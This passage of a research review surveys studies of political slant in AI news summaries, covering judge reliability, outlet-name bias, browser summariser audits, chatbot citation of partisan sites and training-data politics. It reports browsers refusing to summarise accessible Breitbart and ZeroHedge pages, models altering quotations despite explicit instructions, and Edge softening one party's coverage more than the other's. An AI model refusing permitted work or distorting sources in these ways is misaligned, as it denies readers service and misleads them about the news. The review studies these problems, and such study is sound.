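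The faithful summaries matter more to an ordinary reader. The judge accounts for much of their low success rate, which was 38% to 44% across the nine models, compared with 33% for a judge who always answered "centre". In another part of the study, Gemini 3 Pro labelled 12,000 complete articles, and its agreement with AllSides (a kappa of 0.205, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) works out at about 47% correct. So even if a "summary" had repeated its article word for word, the judge would have matched the label only about 47% of the time. On that reckoning, summarising lowered the success rate by roughly 3 to 9 percentage points. The calculation is rough because the two parts of the study used different articles, but it suggests that the summarisers caused much less of the centre-collapse than the success rates alone would indicate.

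All nine models did better with left-leaning instructions than with right-leaning ones, and the four open models produced a recognisably right-leaning summary at most 17% of the time. Either the models write weaker right-wing prose or the judge is worse at spotting it. This result also shows that the index used by Vijay and colleagues is fragile. If a model's "Republican" summaries hardly differ from centrist ones, its default summaries will probably resemble them, and the index could shift towards the Republicans without any change in the default summaries.

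The size and age of the models cannot fully explain why one study found too little centrist content and the other too much, because both tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In FairNews, only 7% of its output counted as centrist. Kennedy and colleagues report that when its summaries missed their target, they drifted to the centre, as the other models' summaries did.

The measures are a more likely cause. FairNews relies on a classifier that seems to rarely choose "centre", while Kennedy and colleagues rely on a judge that chooses it too often. For example, the sentence "The state senate voted 21 to 18 on Tuesday to limit yearly rent increases to 5%" has no obvious slant. A judge that reads it as part of a short, calm summary will probably answer "centre", but a classifier trained on whole articles may label it left or right because of a word such as "limit".

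The tasks also differ. Summarizing one article involves deciding how much of its tone to keep, while combining four also involves choosing what to include from each. Models could therefore soften a single partisan article but give partisan sources too much space when merging several. Applying both measures to the same summaries would show how much of the disagreement comes from using different measures.

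Results can change again when the model has more freedom. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, gave seven models sets of political opinions and asked them to write news articles from them. Most of the 10,850 articles were slanted, and a left-leaning bias persisted even when the opinions were evenly balanced. The models also altered 33% to 38% of quotations so that a supporter appeared to say the opposite, despite explicit instructions not to distort them. A summary that did this would be unfaithful to its source, but writing an article from a list of opinions leaves far more room for invention than shortening an existing article.

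Kennedy and colleagues tested the most capable models in any of these summary experiments, and those models date from 2025. *The Washington Post* has tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on political questions rather than summaries. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, most leaned left, while Gemini presented both perspectives 93% of the time.

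### Changes in framing and tone

Some experiments test only whether a summary changes how a story comes across, not whether it leans left or right. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared summaries by 27 older systems with one-sentence summaries that people wrote for the same BBC articles. It counted a summary as framed if it presented the event through a recognisable interpretation, for example by assigning blame or using evaluative words. For one article, a human writer reported that people in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while a model wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal".

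People framed about 53% of the political stories, more than on any other topic, and nearly all the larger models framed political stories more often than people did. Small models framed less, but often because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Models fine-tuned on the human summaries framed less than the versions without that training, by 8 to 19 percentage points, an early hint that training on example summaries can reduce framing.

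A jury of three GPT models labelled all 15,499 summaries as "framed" or "not framed", and an expert checked 320 of them. The expert considered 77.8% of the checked summaries labelled "framed" to be framed, and 16.3% of those labelled "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi therefore counted each "framed" label as 0.778 of a framed summary and each "not framed" label as 0.163, instead of 1 or 0. If the jury labelled 60% of a model's summaries "framed", the corrected rate would be 53% (0.60 × 0.778 + 0.40 × 0.163).

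This correction is sensible for an average over all the systems. It could be wrong for a single system, because the jury may make different mistakes with GPT-4's fluent prose than with a small model's clumsy output. A high framing rate also doesn't amount to political slant, because a model could call every political story a scandal, whichever party was involved.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, use "framing" to mean simply whether a text is positive, neutral or negative overall. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary, and any difference counted as a change of framing. For Amazon product reviews, three older models changed the label in about 15% of summaries and a fourth, Phi-3-mini, in 34.5%. For 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN, the rates for all four models were between 21.9% and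 26.2%.

Roughly one news summary in four fell into a different category from the interview it summarised, but the changes went both ways. With GPT-3.5, 8.6% of summaries went from neutral to negative and 11.2% from negative to neutral. Hardly any went from positive to negative or the reverse. Some of the changes may come from the labelling, since GPT-4o-mini could put a borderline interview in one category and an accurate summary of it in another. Alessa and colleagues also found that 4% to 6% of the news summaries drew noticeably more on the beginning of the interview than on the middle. This could favour whichever guest spoke first, but none of these figures measures which party gained.

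### When only the name of the source changes

People also ask models to judge how biased an article is, and researchers use models to score summaries for bias. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether such ratings depend on the text or on who published it. They asked each model to rate an article without a source as left (−1), centre (0) or right (+1). They then repeated the request nine times with the same article, naming a different outlet each time, from *The Guardian* and HuffPost to Fox News and Breitbart. An article rated "centre" without a source and "right" when the prompt named Breitbart had a shift of +1.

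They did this with 4,500 articles from AllSides and 1,273 from another collection, using six main models. In all six, the ratings tended to move towards the named outlet's known leaning. Park and Kim score the average size of the shifts (AS) and how often their direction fits the outlet (AC), both from 0 to 1, and combine them:

score = √((AS² + AC²) / 2)

On the AllSides articles, Qwen2.5 had the highest combined score, 0.53, with 0.44 for size and 0.61 for direction. GPT-4.1 had the smallest shifts, at 0.27, but their direction fitted the outlet 53% of the time, giving a combined score of 0.42. The combined score makes models look more biased than they are, because it counts no shift as the right direction for a centrist outlet. A model that ignored every outlet's name would still get a third of the marks for direction and a combined score of 0.24, so GPT-4.1's 0.42 is best compared with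 0.24 rather than zero.

Larger models generally reacted more strongly to the names. Fine-tuned models also reacted more strongly than base models from the same families. This is some evidence that fine-tuning strengthens the reaction, although the experiment does not show which fine-tuning data is responsible. The names had the most effect on articles with little slant of their own, where the text gives a model less information to base a rating on.

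Whether a model should use an outlet's name when rating an article depends on the rating's purpose. The name is evidence about the article, and in the AllSides data it predicts the label almost perfectly, so a model meant only to match those labels should use it. But a reader who asks whether this particular article is biased wants to know about the text, and a good article from Breitbart or *The Guardian* should be able to get a "centre" rating. The models also reacted to invented outlets, which have no past coverage to justify a change in rating. When Park and Kim made up partisan-sounding names by combining parts of real ones, Qwen2.5's ratings moved an average of 0.28 to the left for the left-sounding names and 0.45 to the right for the right-sounding ones.

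*Whose Side Are You On?* (2025) describes a similar effect with YouTube videos. A model changed its label for a video to "conservative" when told that the video came from Newsmax, a conservative channel, though nothing in the title seemed political.

The outlet's name can affect summaries too. Park and Kim had models summarise 450 articles with and without an outlet's name and checked how the summaries portrayed people and organisations. The share of negative portrayals changed by an average of 12 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. However, the models ran with some randomness switched on, so two summaries of one article would have differed even if the outlet's name had no effect. The figure also shows only the size of the change, not its direction. In a small check with ten articles, four of five readers saw a change in political stance in most cases.

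In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested whether models judge a statement differently depending on who is said to have written it. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, such as with no author named or with the statement attributed to "a person from France" or to another model, which produced 192,000 ratings. When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of models, even though the developers were American, Chinese and French.

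Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in DeepSeek's model, which is Chinese, at about 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international politics. In one case, its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning cited the expectation that a Chinese author would support the One-China principle, so the rating depended on whether the author fitted a stereotype. Agreement is different from a bias rating, but asking a model to assess an opinion piece with the byline attached carries a similar risk.

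### How well models and classifiers detect slant

Removing names helps only if the judge can read the text well, and off-the-shelf models do this poorly. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared models' labels with those of AllSides experts on 9,830 articles. It used macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and averages the results, with 100 as a perfect score. GPT-4o-mini scored 50 and Llama 3.3 55. After fine-tuning on expert labels, GPT-4o-mini reached 72. In the test by Kennedy and colleagues, none of the nine models scored above 46 on the same scale, so the problem seems to persist in newer models.

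Chatterjee also looked at what drives the labels. Coding left as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, she estimated how far a label moves when an article's tone towards Donald Trump goes from fairly unfavourable to fairly favourable:

| Who labelled the articles | Shift to the right |
|---|---|
| AllSides experts | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.32 |

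The untuned models reacted about twice as strongly as the experts. The experts' figure falls just short of statistical significance, and Llama's may be inflated because Llama also measured the tone. Still, GPT-4o-mini shows the same pattern. An untuned model used as a judge could mark a summary as right-leaning just because it reports good news for Trump, even if the news is accurate and the wording is flat.

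A judge's errors can also depend on the subject. When Zhang and colleagues had four models label articles, all four erred towards "right" on election stories, and all but GPT erred towards "left" on stories about race. Gemini was the most likely to call a partisan article centrist, which fits the suspicion that a Gemini judge produced part of the centre-collapse. It was also better at recognising right-leaning articles than left-leaning ones. If Gemini 3 Pro shares this trait, the weak right-leaning summaries are more likely to be due to the models that wrote them.

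Averaging several judges removes some of the noise. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average score of three model judges with that of three people on 100 political answers, chosen from the condition where the judges agreed least. The correlation was 0.626, so the models' average accounts for about 39% (0.626²) of the variation in the people's average. A correlation of that size is useful for comparing two large sets of texts but much too weak for judging a single text. Judges from similar models may also share a bias, which averaging does not remove.

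Another remedy is to have the same judge rate both the article and its summary, and use only the difference between the ratings. If the judge places everything half a step too far left, the error cancels out. Xia and colleagues used this approach for browser summarisers and found that the summaries usually weakened the article's slant. But the errors cancel only if they are the same for long and short texts. A 100-word summary contains fewer clues than a 1,000-word article, so a judge that answers "centre" when there are few clues may rate the summary as less slanted even if its slant is unchanged.

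## Audits of the summarisers people use

An audit tests a finished product as its users encounter it. It covers the model and everything the company has built around it, including the system prompt, any search engine and the software that extracts text from web pages. A browser's summary feature works on the article the reader has open, but a chatbot answering a question about the news usually has to find the articles first. Audits of chatbots doing this have produced much more alarming results.

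### Summaries made in the browser

For their audit of browsers, Xia and colleagues sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American outlets, five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning. In February and March 2026, they used software to open each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and collect each browser's default summary. All three browsers produced a usable summary for 13,777 articles, giving a total of 41,331 summaries.

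GPT-5.5 measured accuracy by checking each sentence of a summary against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% included something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, followed by Comet with 83.4% and Chrome with 76.6%. In each browser, accuracy was almost the same for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

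Most of the errors were small. An annotator checked 880 sentences and found a fault in 163, but only nine of those were outright inventions. The most common fault, in 51 sentences, was attributing a statement to the wrong person. This often happened when a summary merged two speakers, turning "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y". Such errors can matter a lot in political news. If a summary of the rent story merged the budget office with the opposition leader, readers would think an official forecaster had joined in a partisan attack.

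GPT-5.2 rated the slant of every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. The summary was less slanted than the article for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, and 94.7% of neutral articles had a neutral summary. According to Xia and colleagues, *What Stays and What Goes* (Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi, 2026), which used chatbots and custom prompts, also found that summaries reduce slant and that they differ between liberal and conservative outlets.

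These averages hide large differences between the browsers, which show up in the overall mix of texts:

| Texts | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 21.2% | 60.8% | 18.0% |
| Edge summaries | 15.8% | 74.8% | 9.4% |
| Chrome summaries | 16.7% | 67.9% | 15.5% |
| Comet summaries | 19.4% | 62.7% | 17.9% |

Comet's summaries had nearly the same mix of political leanings as the articles. It softened some slanted articles but gave some neutral ones a slant. Edge nearly halved the share of right-leaning texts but cut the left-leaning share by only a quarter. Even so, the average Edge summary was just 0.04 points further left than the average article, on a scale where "centre" and "left of centre" are one point apart. The averages for Chrome and Comet moved about 0.01 points to the right.

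The averages also combine topics with different results. On immigration, 36% of right-leaning articles got a more neutral summary, compared with 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, the figures were 33% for right-leaning articles and 45% for left-leaning ones.

These figures are only as reliable as GPT-5.2's slant ratings. To check the ratings, Xia and colleagues had two people label 25 articles and their 75 summaries. GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them on 80% of the slant ratings, about as often as the two people agreed with each other (79%). However, about two-thirds of the texts in the full study were neutral, so a judge that always answered "neutral" would be right about two-thirds of the time on a similar sample. GPT-5.2's macro-F1 was only 47 out of 100, although most of its mistakes were off by one point. The check also included just 25 summaries from each browser,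 too few to show whether GPT-5.2 judges one browser's style more accurately than another's.

Summaries also changed the mood of the news. They reduced anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it, but introduced fear in 11.7% of the articles that expressed none, usually by cutting the context and qualifications that had made the news less worrying. One article began by reporting that firefighters had a fire under control and then described how it started. The summaries contained the same facts but began with the outbreak, which made the event sound more frightening.

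### Softer on one party than the other

GPT-5.2 also labelled each text as positive, neutral or negative towards each party. The table shows how often the summary of a positive or negative article was more neutral than the article.

| Article's attitude | Number of articles | More neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 41.2% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 22.6% |
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 34.9% |
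| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 33.3% |

The summaries toned down praise of Republicans most often and criticism of Republicans least often. All three browsers showed this gap, and the articles' topics, lengths and outlets do not explain it. In a statistical model that accounted for these factors, the odds that Chrome would tone down a pro-Republican article were 3.7 times the odds for an anti-Republican one.

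Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles alongside their summaries to look for an explanation. They found that articles usually convey praise through positive framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which are easily lost in a summary. Criticism more often consists of specific charges against a politician or policy, and without them there would be little to summarise.

On its own, this explanation predicts that praise of Democrats would also disappear much more often than criticism of Democrats, but it hardly did. Xia and colleagues add that criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in an article that mainly praises Republicans, and summaries tend to drop side themes. The article labels are consistent with this: 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, while 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

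Together, the two explanations fit all four rates. But both are based on just five articles of each kind, and Xia and colleagues came up with them after seeing the results. A better test would swap only the parties' names in an article and check whether the browser treats the two versions alike.

The gap also affected the news as a whole less than one might expect from the percentages, because the sample had five times as many anti-Republican articles as pro-Republican ones. Negative articles about Republicans outnumbered positive ones by 24.4% of the sample. For Democrats the figure was 10.0%, so the coverage was 14.4 percentage points more negative towards Republicans. In the summaries, that difference was 15.2 points in Edge, 13.8 in Comet and 12.8 in Chrome. Overall, the summaries treated the parties about as unequally as the articles did, but someone who mostly reads pro-Republican articles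 would have seen much more of their own side's case toned down.

The evidence of bias is stronger for Edge. It gave a more neutral summary to 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome (28% and 30%) and Comet (19% and 21%) had no such gap. All three browsers summarised the same articles, so the wording of the articles cannot explain why only Edge had the gap. The shortness of summaries might make a judge see less slant in all of them, but it cannot explain Edge's gap either.

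Xia and colleagues compared 15 sets of summaries to see what Edge was doing. Comet wrote that one article "argues that blaming Trump" for something is misleading, while Edge wrote that the article "discusses whether Trump is responsible". Edge's wording sounds more neutral but is less faithful, because it partly hides that the article took a side. Edge usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary", but sometimes it replaces "concise" with "neutral". It did this in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of its summaries of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content more strongly.

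An audit cannot show where such a bias comes from, because several causes could produce the same summaries. Microsoft might have put an instruction about neutrality in the system prompt, and the model might apply it more readily to some articles than to others. The fine-tuning data might have included more examples in which a neutral summary replaced a right-leaning claim, or raters might have preferred such summaries. The model could also have learned the bias in pretraining, if pro-Republican claims were disputed more often in the text it learned from.

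Separating the effects of a summariser's parts, such as its system prompt and its training examples, requires changing one part and keeping the rest fixed. Outsiders cannot do this with Edge. The word "neutral" in Edge's openings could come from an instruction, or the model could just as well have learned it from example summaries. Companies also keep changing their models and prompts, so an audit from early 2026 may no longer describe the current product.

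### How the outlet affects the summary

The browsers' summaries depended partly on who published the article. Right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets got a more neutral summary 62% of the time, compared with 42% for those in centrist outlets. When the summary of a neutral article leaned to one side, it tended to be the outlet's side. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got a right-leaning summary and 1% a left-leaning one.

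This resembles the effect Park and Kim found, in which models rated the same article differently depending on the outlet named in the prompt. A browser's model may be influenced by the outlet's name on the page, and the judge may be too if the summary mentions the outlet. But the browser audit did not test the same article under different outlet names. A "neutral" article from a right-leaning outlet may contain a slight slant that GPT-5.2 did not detect in the long text but detected in the short one.

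Xia and colleagues had planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge but dropped them because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages, even though the articles were accessible. On Breitbart's pages, Comet replied that the user's or organisation's settings prevented access.

Readers of these sites therefore lose a feature that readers of other sites have, and measuring slant in summaries will not reveal this. The refusals don't seem to come from a simple rule against right-wing or low-quality outlets, because the browsers did summarise One America News Network (OANN), which was nearly the furthest right of the 15 outlets and had the lowest quality rating. The companies may keep lists of blocked sites, or the publishers may have restricted access by AI tools. The sample had no left-leaning outlet as far from the centre as OANN or Fox News, so it cannot show whether browsers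 refuse comparable sites on the left.

### Chatbots that find the news themselves

Someone who asks a chatbot "what happened with the rent bill?" relies on its choice of articles as well as its summary of them. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well six chatbots find and report recent news. Over 14 days in February 2026, they used a model to write 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC stories in six languages, and let the chatbots search the web for the answers.

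Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 85% correctly and the older GPT-4o mini 69%. When the chatbots answered without a list of options, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 percentage points.

More than 70% of the errors were search failures, in which the chatbots found the wrong source or no relevant content. When they found a correct source, they almost always got the answer right. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For the Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English-language Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues did not measure political slant, but the Hindi results show how a search can replace local journalists' account of an event with someone else's.

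A false premise in the user's question can also distort the answer. When Suzgun and colleagues slipped a subtle false premise into the questions, models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70%. The most easily misled model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The bill in the example only caps rent increases at 5%, but a tenant who asks "why did the senate ban rent increases?" may get a confident explanation of a ban that does not exist. People often repeat their own side's version of a story when they ask about it, so supporters and opponents of the bill could get different news.

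Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) studied which outlets models choose in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked three models for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and American tariffs, and compared the results with Google News. GPT-4o mini returned almost as many links as Google News (1,657 against 1,677), but from fewer than half as many websites (127 against 291).

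Minici and colleagues also calculated a Gini index, which is 0 if every website gets the same number of links and approaches 1 if a single website gets nearly all of them. It was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini, 0.65 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google News. Compared with Google News, GPT-4o mini favoured right-leaning and more factual outlets, Claude leaned slightly to the right and Gemini modestly to the left.

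This is compatible with *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, in which right-leaning outlets made up at most 1.2% of the news citations. Minici and colleagues compared the models with Google News, and a chatbot can cite more right-leaning outlets than Google News does and still cite few of them. The researchers also cite earlier work that found a left-leaning bias in Google's own choice of outlets.

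### Partisan sites that look like local news

A chatbot can also pass on slant by citing a political group's website as if it were an ordinary newspaper. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this before the American midterm elections of November 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that resemble local news outlets. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer described a cited site as partisan. In 13 answers (7.7%), the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

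ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so both figures have a margin of error of around 18 percentage points. The difference between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the order of the five chatbots in between is very uncertain.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbots preferred the left. To find out whether they did, an auditor would have to compare how often the chatbots cited each side's sites with how many relevant articles each side had published.

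The 48.2% figure is weak evidence of how often voters see such sites, because NewsGuard built its questions around them. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings of the sources chatbots cite.

In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that ChatGPT cited a group of these sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Ten sites each promoted one Democrat in a competitive U.S. House race, and ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test (Bot Mutiny, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*, 2026). NPR could not find out who runs the sites.

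In one test, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district care about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan, and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann. ChatGPT may well have summarised the Beacon faithfully, in which case checking the summary against its source would have found nothing wrong. The difference between ChatGPT and Google's products suggests that companies can keep such sites out of their answers, although Gemini cited partisan sites in 41.7% of its answers in NewsGuard's test.

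Chatbots seem to handle outright falsehoods better. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to chatbots and search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", though some of the AI summaries above search results called for more caution. One likely reason is that a chatbot can find other articles that contradict a false story. This doesn't help when a site prints only true, flattering stories about one candidate, because there is no false claim to contradict.

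A much larger study used questions that voters really ask, most of them taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes the study, which was conducted for the group Innovating for the Public Good and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from chatbots and Google's AI search features. The researchers also asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races, and partisan outlets made up 8.3% of the citations in those answers.

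Gardner's 8.3% is a share of citations, so it can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's 48.2%, which is the share of answers with at least one partisan citation. The answers in Gardner's study had about ten citations each. If each citation independently had an 8.3% chance of going to a partisan outlet, then 1 − 0.917¹⁰, or 58%, of answers would have at least one. The real share is probably lower, because partisan citations tend to occur together. The two studies may also define "partisan outlet" differently, but their results are compatible.

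### Why chatbots look worse than browsers

The worst figure comes from Forum AI, which had experts judge 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a 90% chance that an answer about the midterm elections is flawed, meaning that it gets a fact wrong, clearly favours one political side or cites an outlet controlled by a foreign state. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the election answers had at least one factual error. More than half of all election answers must therefore have failed only on bias or sources, but the 90% figure does not show how many leaned left or right.

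Gardner reports a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers, and a clear error or misleading claim in 10.9%. Both studies asked leading chatbots about the same elections, so much of the difference must come from which questions they asked and how strictly the judges graded the answers. Without those details, readers can learn little about a chatbot from its headline failure rate.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC also reported serious problems in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which tested chatbots on questions about the news. Xia and colleagues cite it among the audits in which chatbots introduced factual errors, distorted source material or failed to attribute information correctly. They consider browser summaries far more accurate than those audits suggest.

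The browsers have an easier job because they start with the right article, while a chatbot has to find one, decide whether to trust it and often combine it with others. Suzgun and colleagues' results support this explanation, since the chatbots they tested made most of their errors in searching and few in reading a correct source.

But part of the difference comes from how the auditors count. Xia and colleagues give the share of sentences that the article supports, while Forum AI counts an answer as a failure if it has one serious flaw. A ten-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 90% by the first method and can fail by the second. In Xia and colleagues' audit, 42.1% of Comet's summaries, 25.3% of Edge's and 12.1% of Chrome's had no unsupported sentences. If one unsupported sentence were enough to fail a summary, the browsers' failure rates would be 58%, 75% and 88%, although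 most of those failures would be minor slips that Forum AI's experts might have let pass.

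## Political content in training data

Nobody outside Microsoft can check whether the training data explains why Edge tones down right-leaning articles, because the company does not publish that data. A few developers do publish theirs. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has released the pretraining and fine-tuning data for its OLMo models, along with copies of the model saved after each stage of training. Researchers can therefore compare the political slant of the training text with that of the model's answers.

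### How researchers measure the politics of a training set

A pretraining set can contain trillions of words, so researchers either search it for particular topics or draw a random sample. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) searched five public text collections for keywords related to 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. For a case about execution by lethal injection, they found 206 documents in Dolma, OLMo's pretraining data. Llama 3 70B scored each document from 1 (strongly against the court's decision) to 5 (strongly for it), and the researchers used the average as the collection's position on the case. They then asked eight models a question about each case. The models' answers tracked the pretraining text but did not closely match the opinions of Americans who had answered the same questions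 in a survey.

A keyword search only finds text about disputes the researchers thought of, so it cannot show how much of a training set is political. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, took random samples instead. They studied three models whose pretraining data does not overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The September 2026 version of their study has five steps:

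1. Draw documents at random from each training set, leaving out code, mathematics and anything not in English. The samples range from about 145,000 to 474,000 documents.
2. Have two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, label each document left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. The prompt tells them to consider vocabulary, policy positions and what the document leaves out. A document counts as political if either model thinks it is, and Gemma's label decides if they choose opposite sides.
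3. Have a third model, GPT-5.4 mini, decide whether documents support or oppose each of eight policies, such as limits on immigration or a larger welfare state. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the training set's stance is (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*), which runs from −1 to 1.
4. Ask the trained model whether it agrees with 239 statements from European websites that help people decide how to vote. The researchers put each statement in 72 ways and collect 30 answers to each, or 2,160 answers per statement. These give the model's stance on the same eight policies, again from −1 to 1.
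5. Calculate how closely the eight stances in the data correlate with the eight in the model's answers.

In RefinedWeb, Falcon 2's pretraining data, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of (839 − 217) / (839 + 217) = 0.59. On limiting immigration, 234 documents were in favour and 280 against, so the stance is only −0.09.

### More left-leaning text than right-leaning text

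Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training set:

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
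| OLMo 3, preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

At least 93% of each sample was neutral, and most of the neutral text had nothing to do with politics. Fine-tuning data contained less political text than pretraining data, but that text was much more lopsided. The supervised fine-tuning data of OLMo 2, the previous version, was even more lopsided, with 2,863 left-leaning documents in the sample and 242 right-leaning ones, about 12 to 1.

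Much of the political text in fine-tuning data seems to be about equality. In OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning data, 1,466 documents supported a "liberal society", meaning civil rights, minority protections and gender equality, and 43 opposed it. That is more than the stances on the other seven policies combined. Common topics in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data feature words such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "harmful", so some of these documents are probably examples of a model declining an offensive request. Training on such examples might change how a model writes about minorities without changing how it reports on rent caps.

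The ratio for preference tuning is harder to interpret because the model learns from the difference between the two answers in each pair, which a count of left-leaning documents does not measure. All the fine-tuning figures also come from a single developer, so they are weak evidence about the data used to train ChatGPT or Gemini.

The classifier makes mistakes, and it makes more of them on one side. On 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. When it did call an article left or right, it was correct 83% and 80% of the time. If the same error rates applied to OLMo 3's main pretraining data, the true ratio would be about 2.3 instead of 1.77:

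1.77 × (0.83 / 0.59) / (0.80 / 0.75) ≈ 2.3

However, the error rates are unlikely to be the same. Neutral documents made up 39% of the test but make up about 94% of the training data, so if the classifier wrongly labelled even 2% of them as political, about a third of the documents it called political would be neutral. These errors would make the ratio too high or too low, depending on which side the classifier tends to pick when it is wrong. Ceron and colleagues also tested it on 145 political documents from OLMo's training data, where it found 81% of the left-leaning and 89% of the right-leaning ones. This test included no neutral documents, so it could not reveal false alarms.

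They also checked the result by web address, using a list of 94 popular American news sites. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents from these sites. This is weaker support than it sounds, because 74 of the 94 outlets count as left-leaning. A training set with the same number of articles from every outlet would already get 79% of them from left-leaning outlets.

All six training sets likely contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, though the exact ratios are much less certain. The imbalance appears in every set, and the classifier is known to miss left-leaning text, which would make the imbalance look smaller than it is.

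### Whether the models' answers follow the data

The stances in the data and in the models' answers correlate at an average of *r* = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation ranges from 0.91 to 0.96 across the stages of OLMo 3 and is 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia it is 0.66, which is not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many unusable answers. Five of the seven comparisons in the average involve OLMo 3.

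A correlation of 0.88 sounds like strong evidence that models pick up their positions from the data, but the choice of policies makes a high figure likely. Four of the eight policies are left-wing and four are right-wing. Any two sources that lean left will tend to score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest, which is enough to produce a strong correlation. Here is an invented example:

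| | Left-wing policies | Right-wing policies |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | −0.3, −0.4, −0.5, −0.6 |
| Model's answers | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 |

The model's support is strongest for the left-wing policy that the data supports least, and the order is exactly reversed within each group, yet the correlation is still 0.88. The real figure therefore mostly confirms that the data and the models both lean left. It is poor evidence that a model's stance on a particular issue, such as immigration, comes from the text about that issue.

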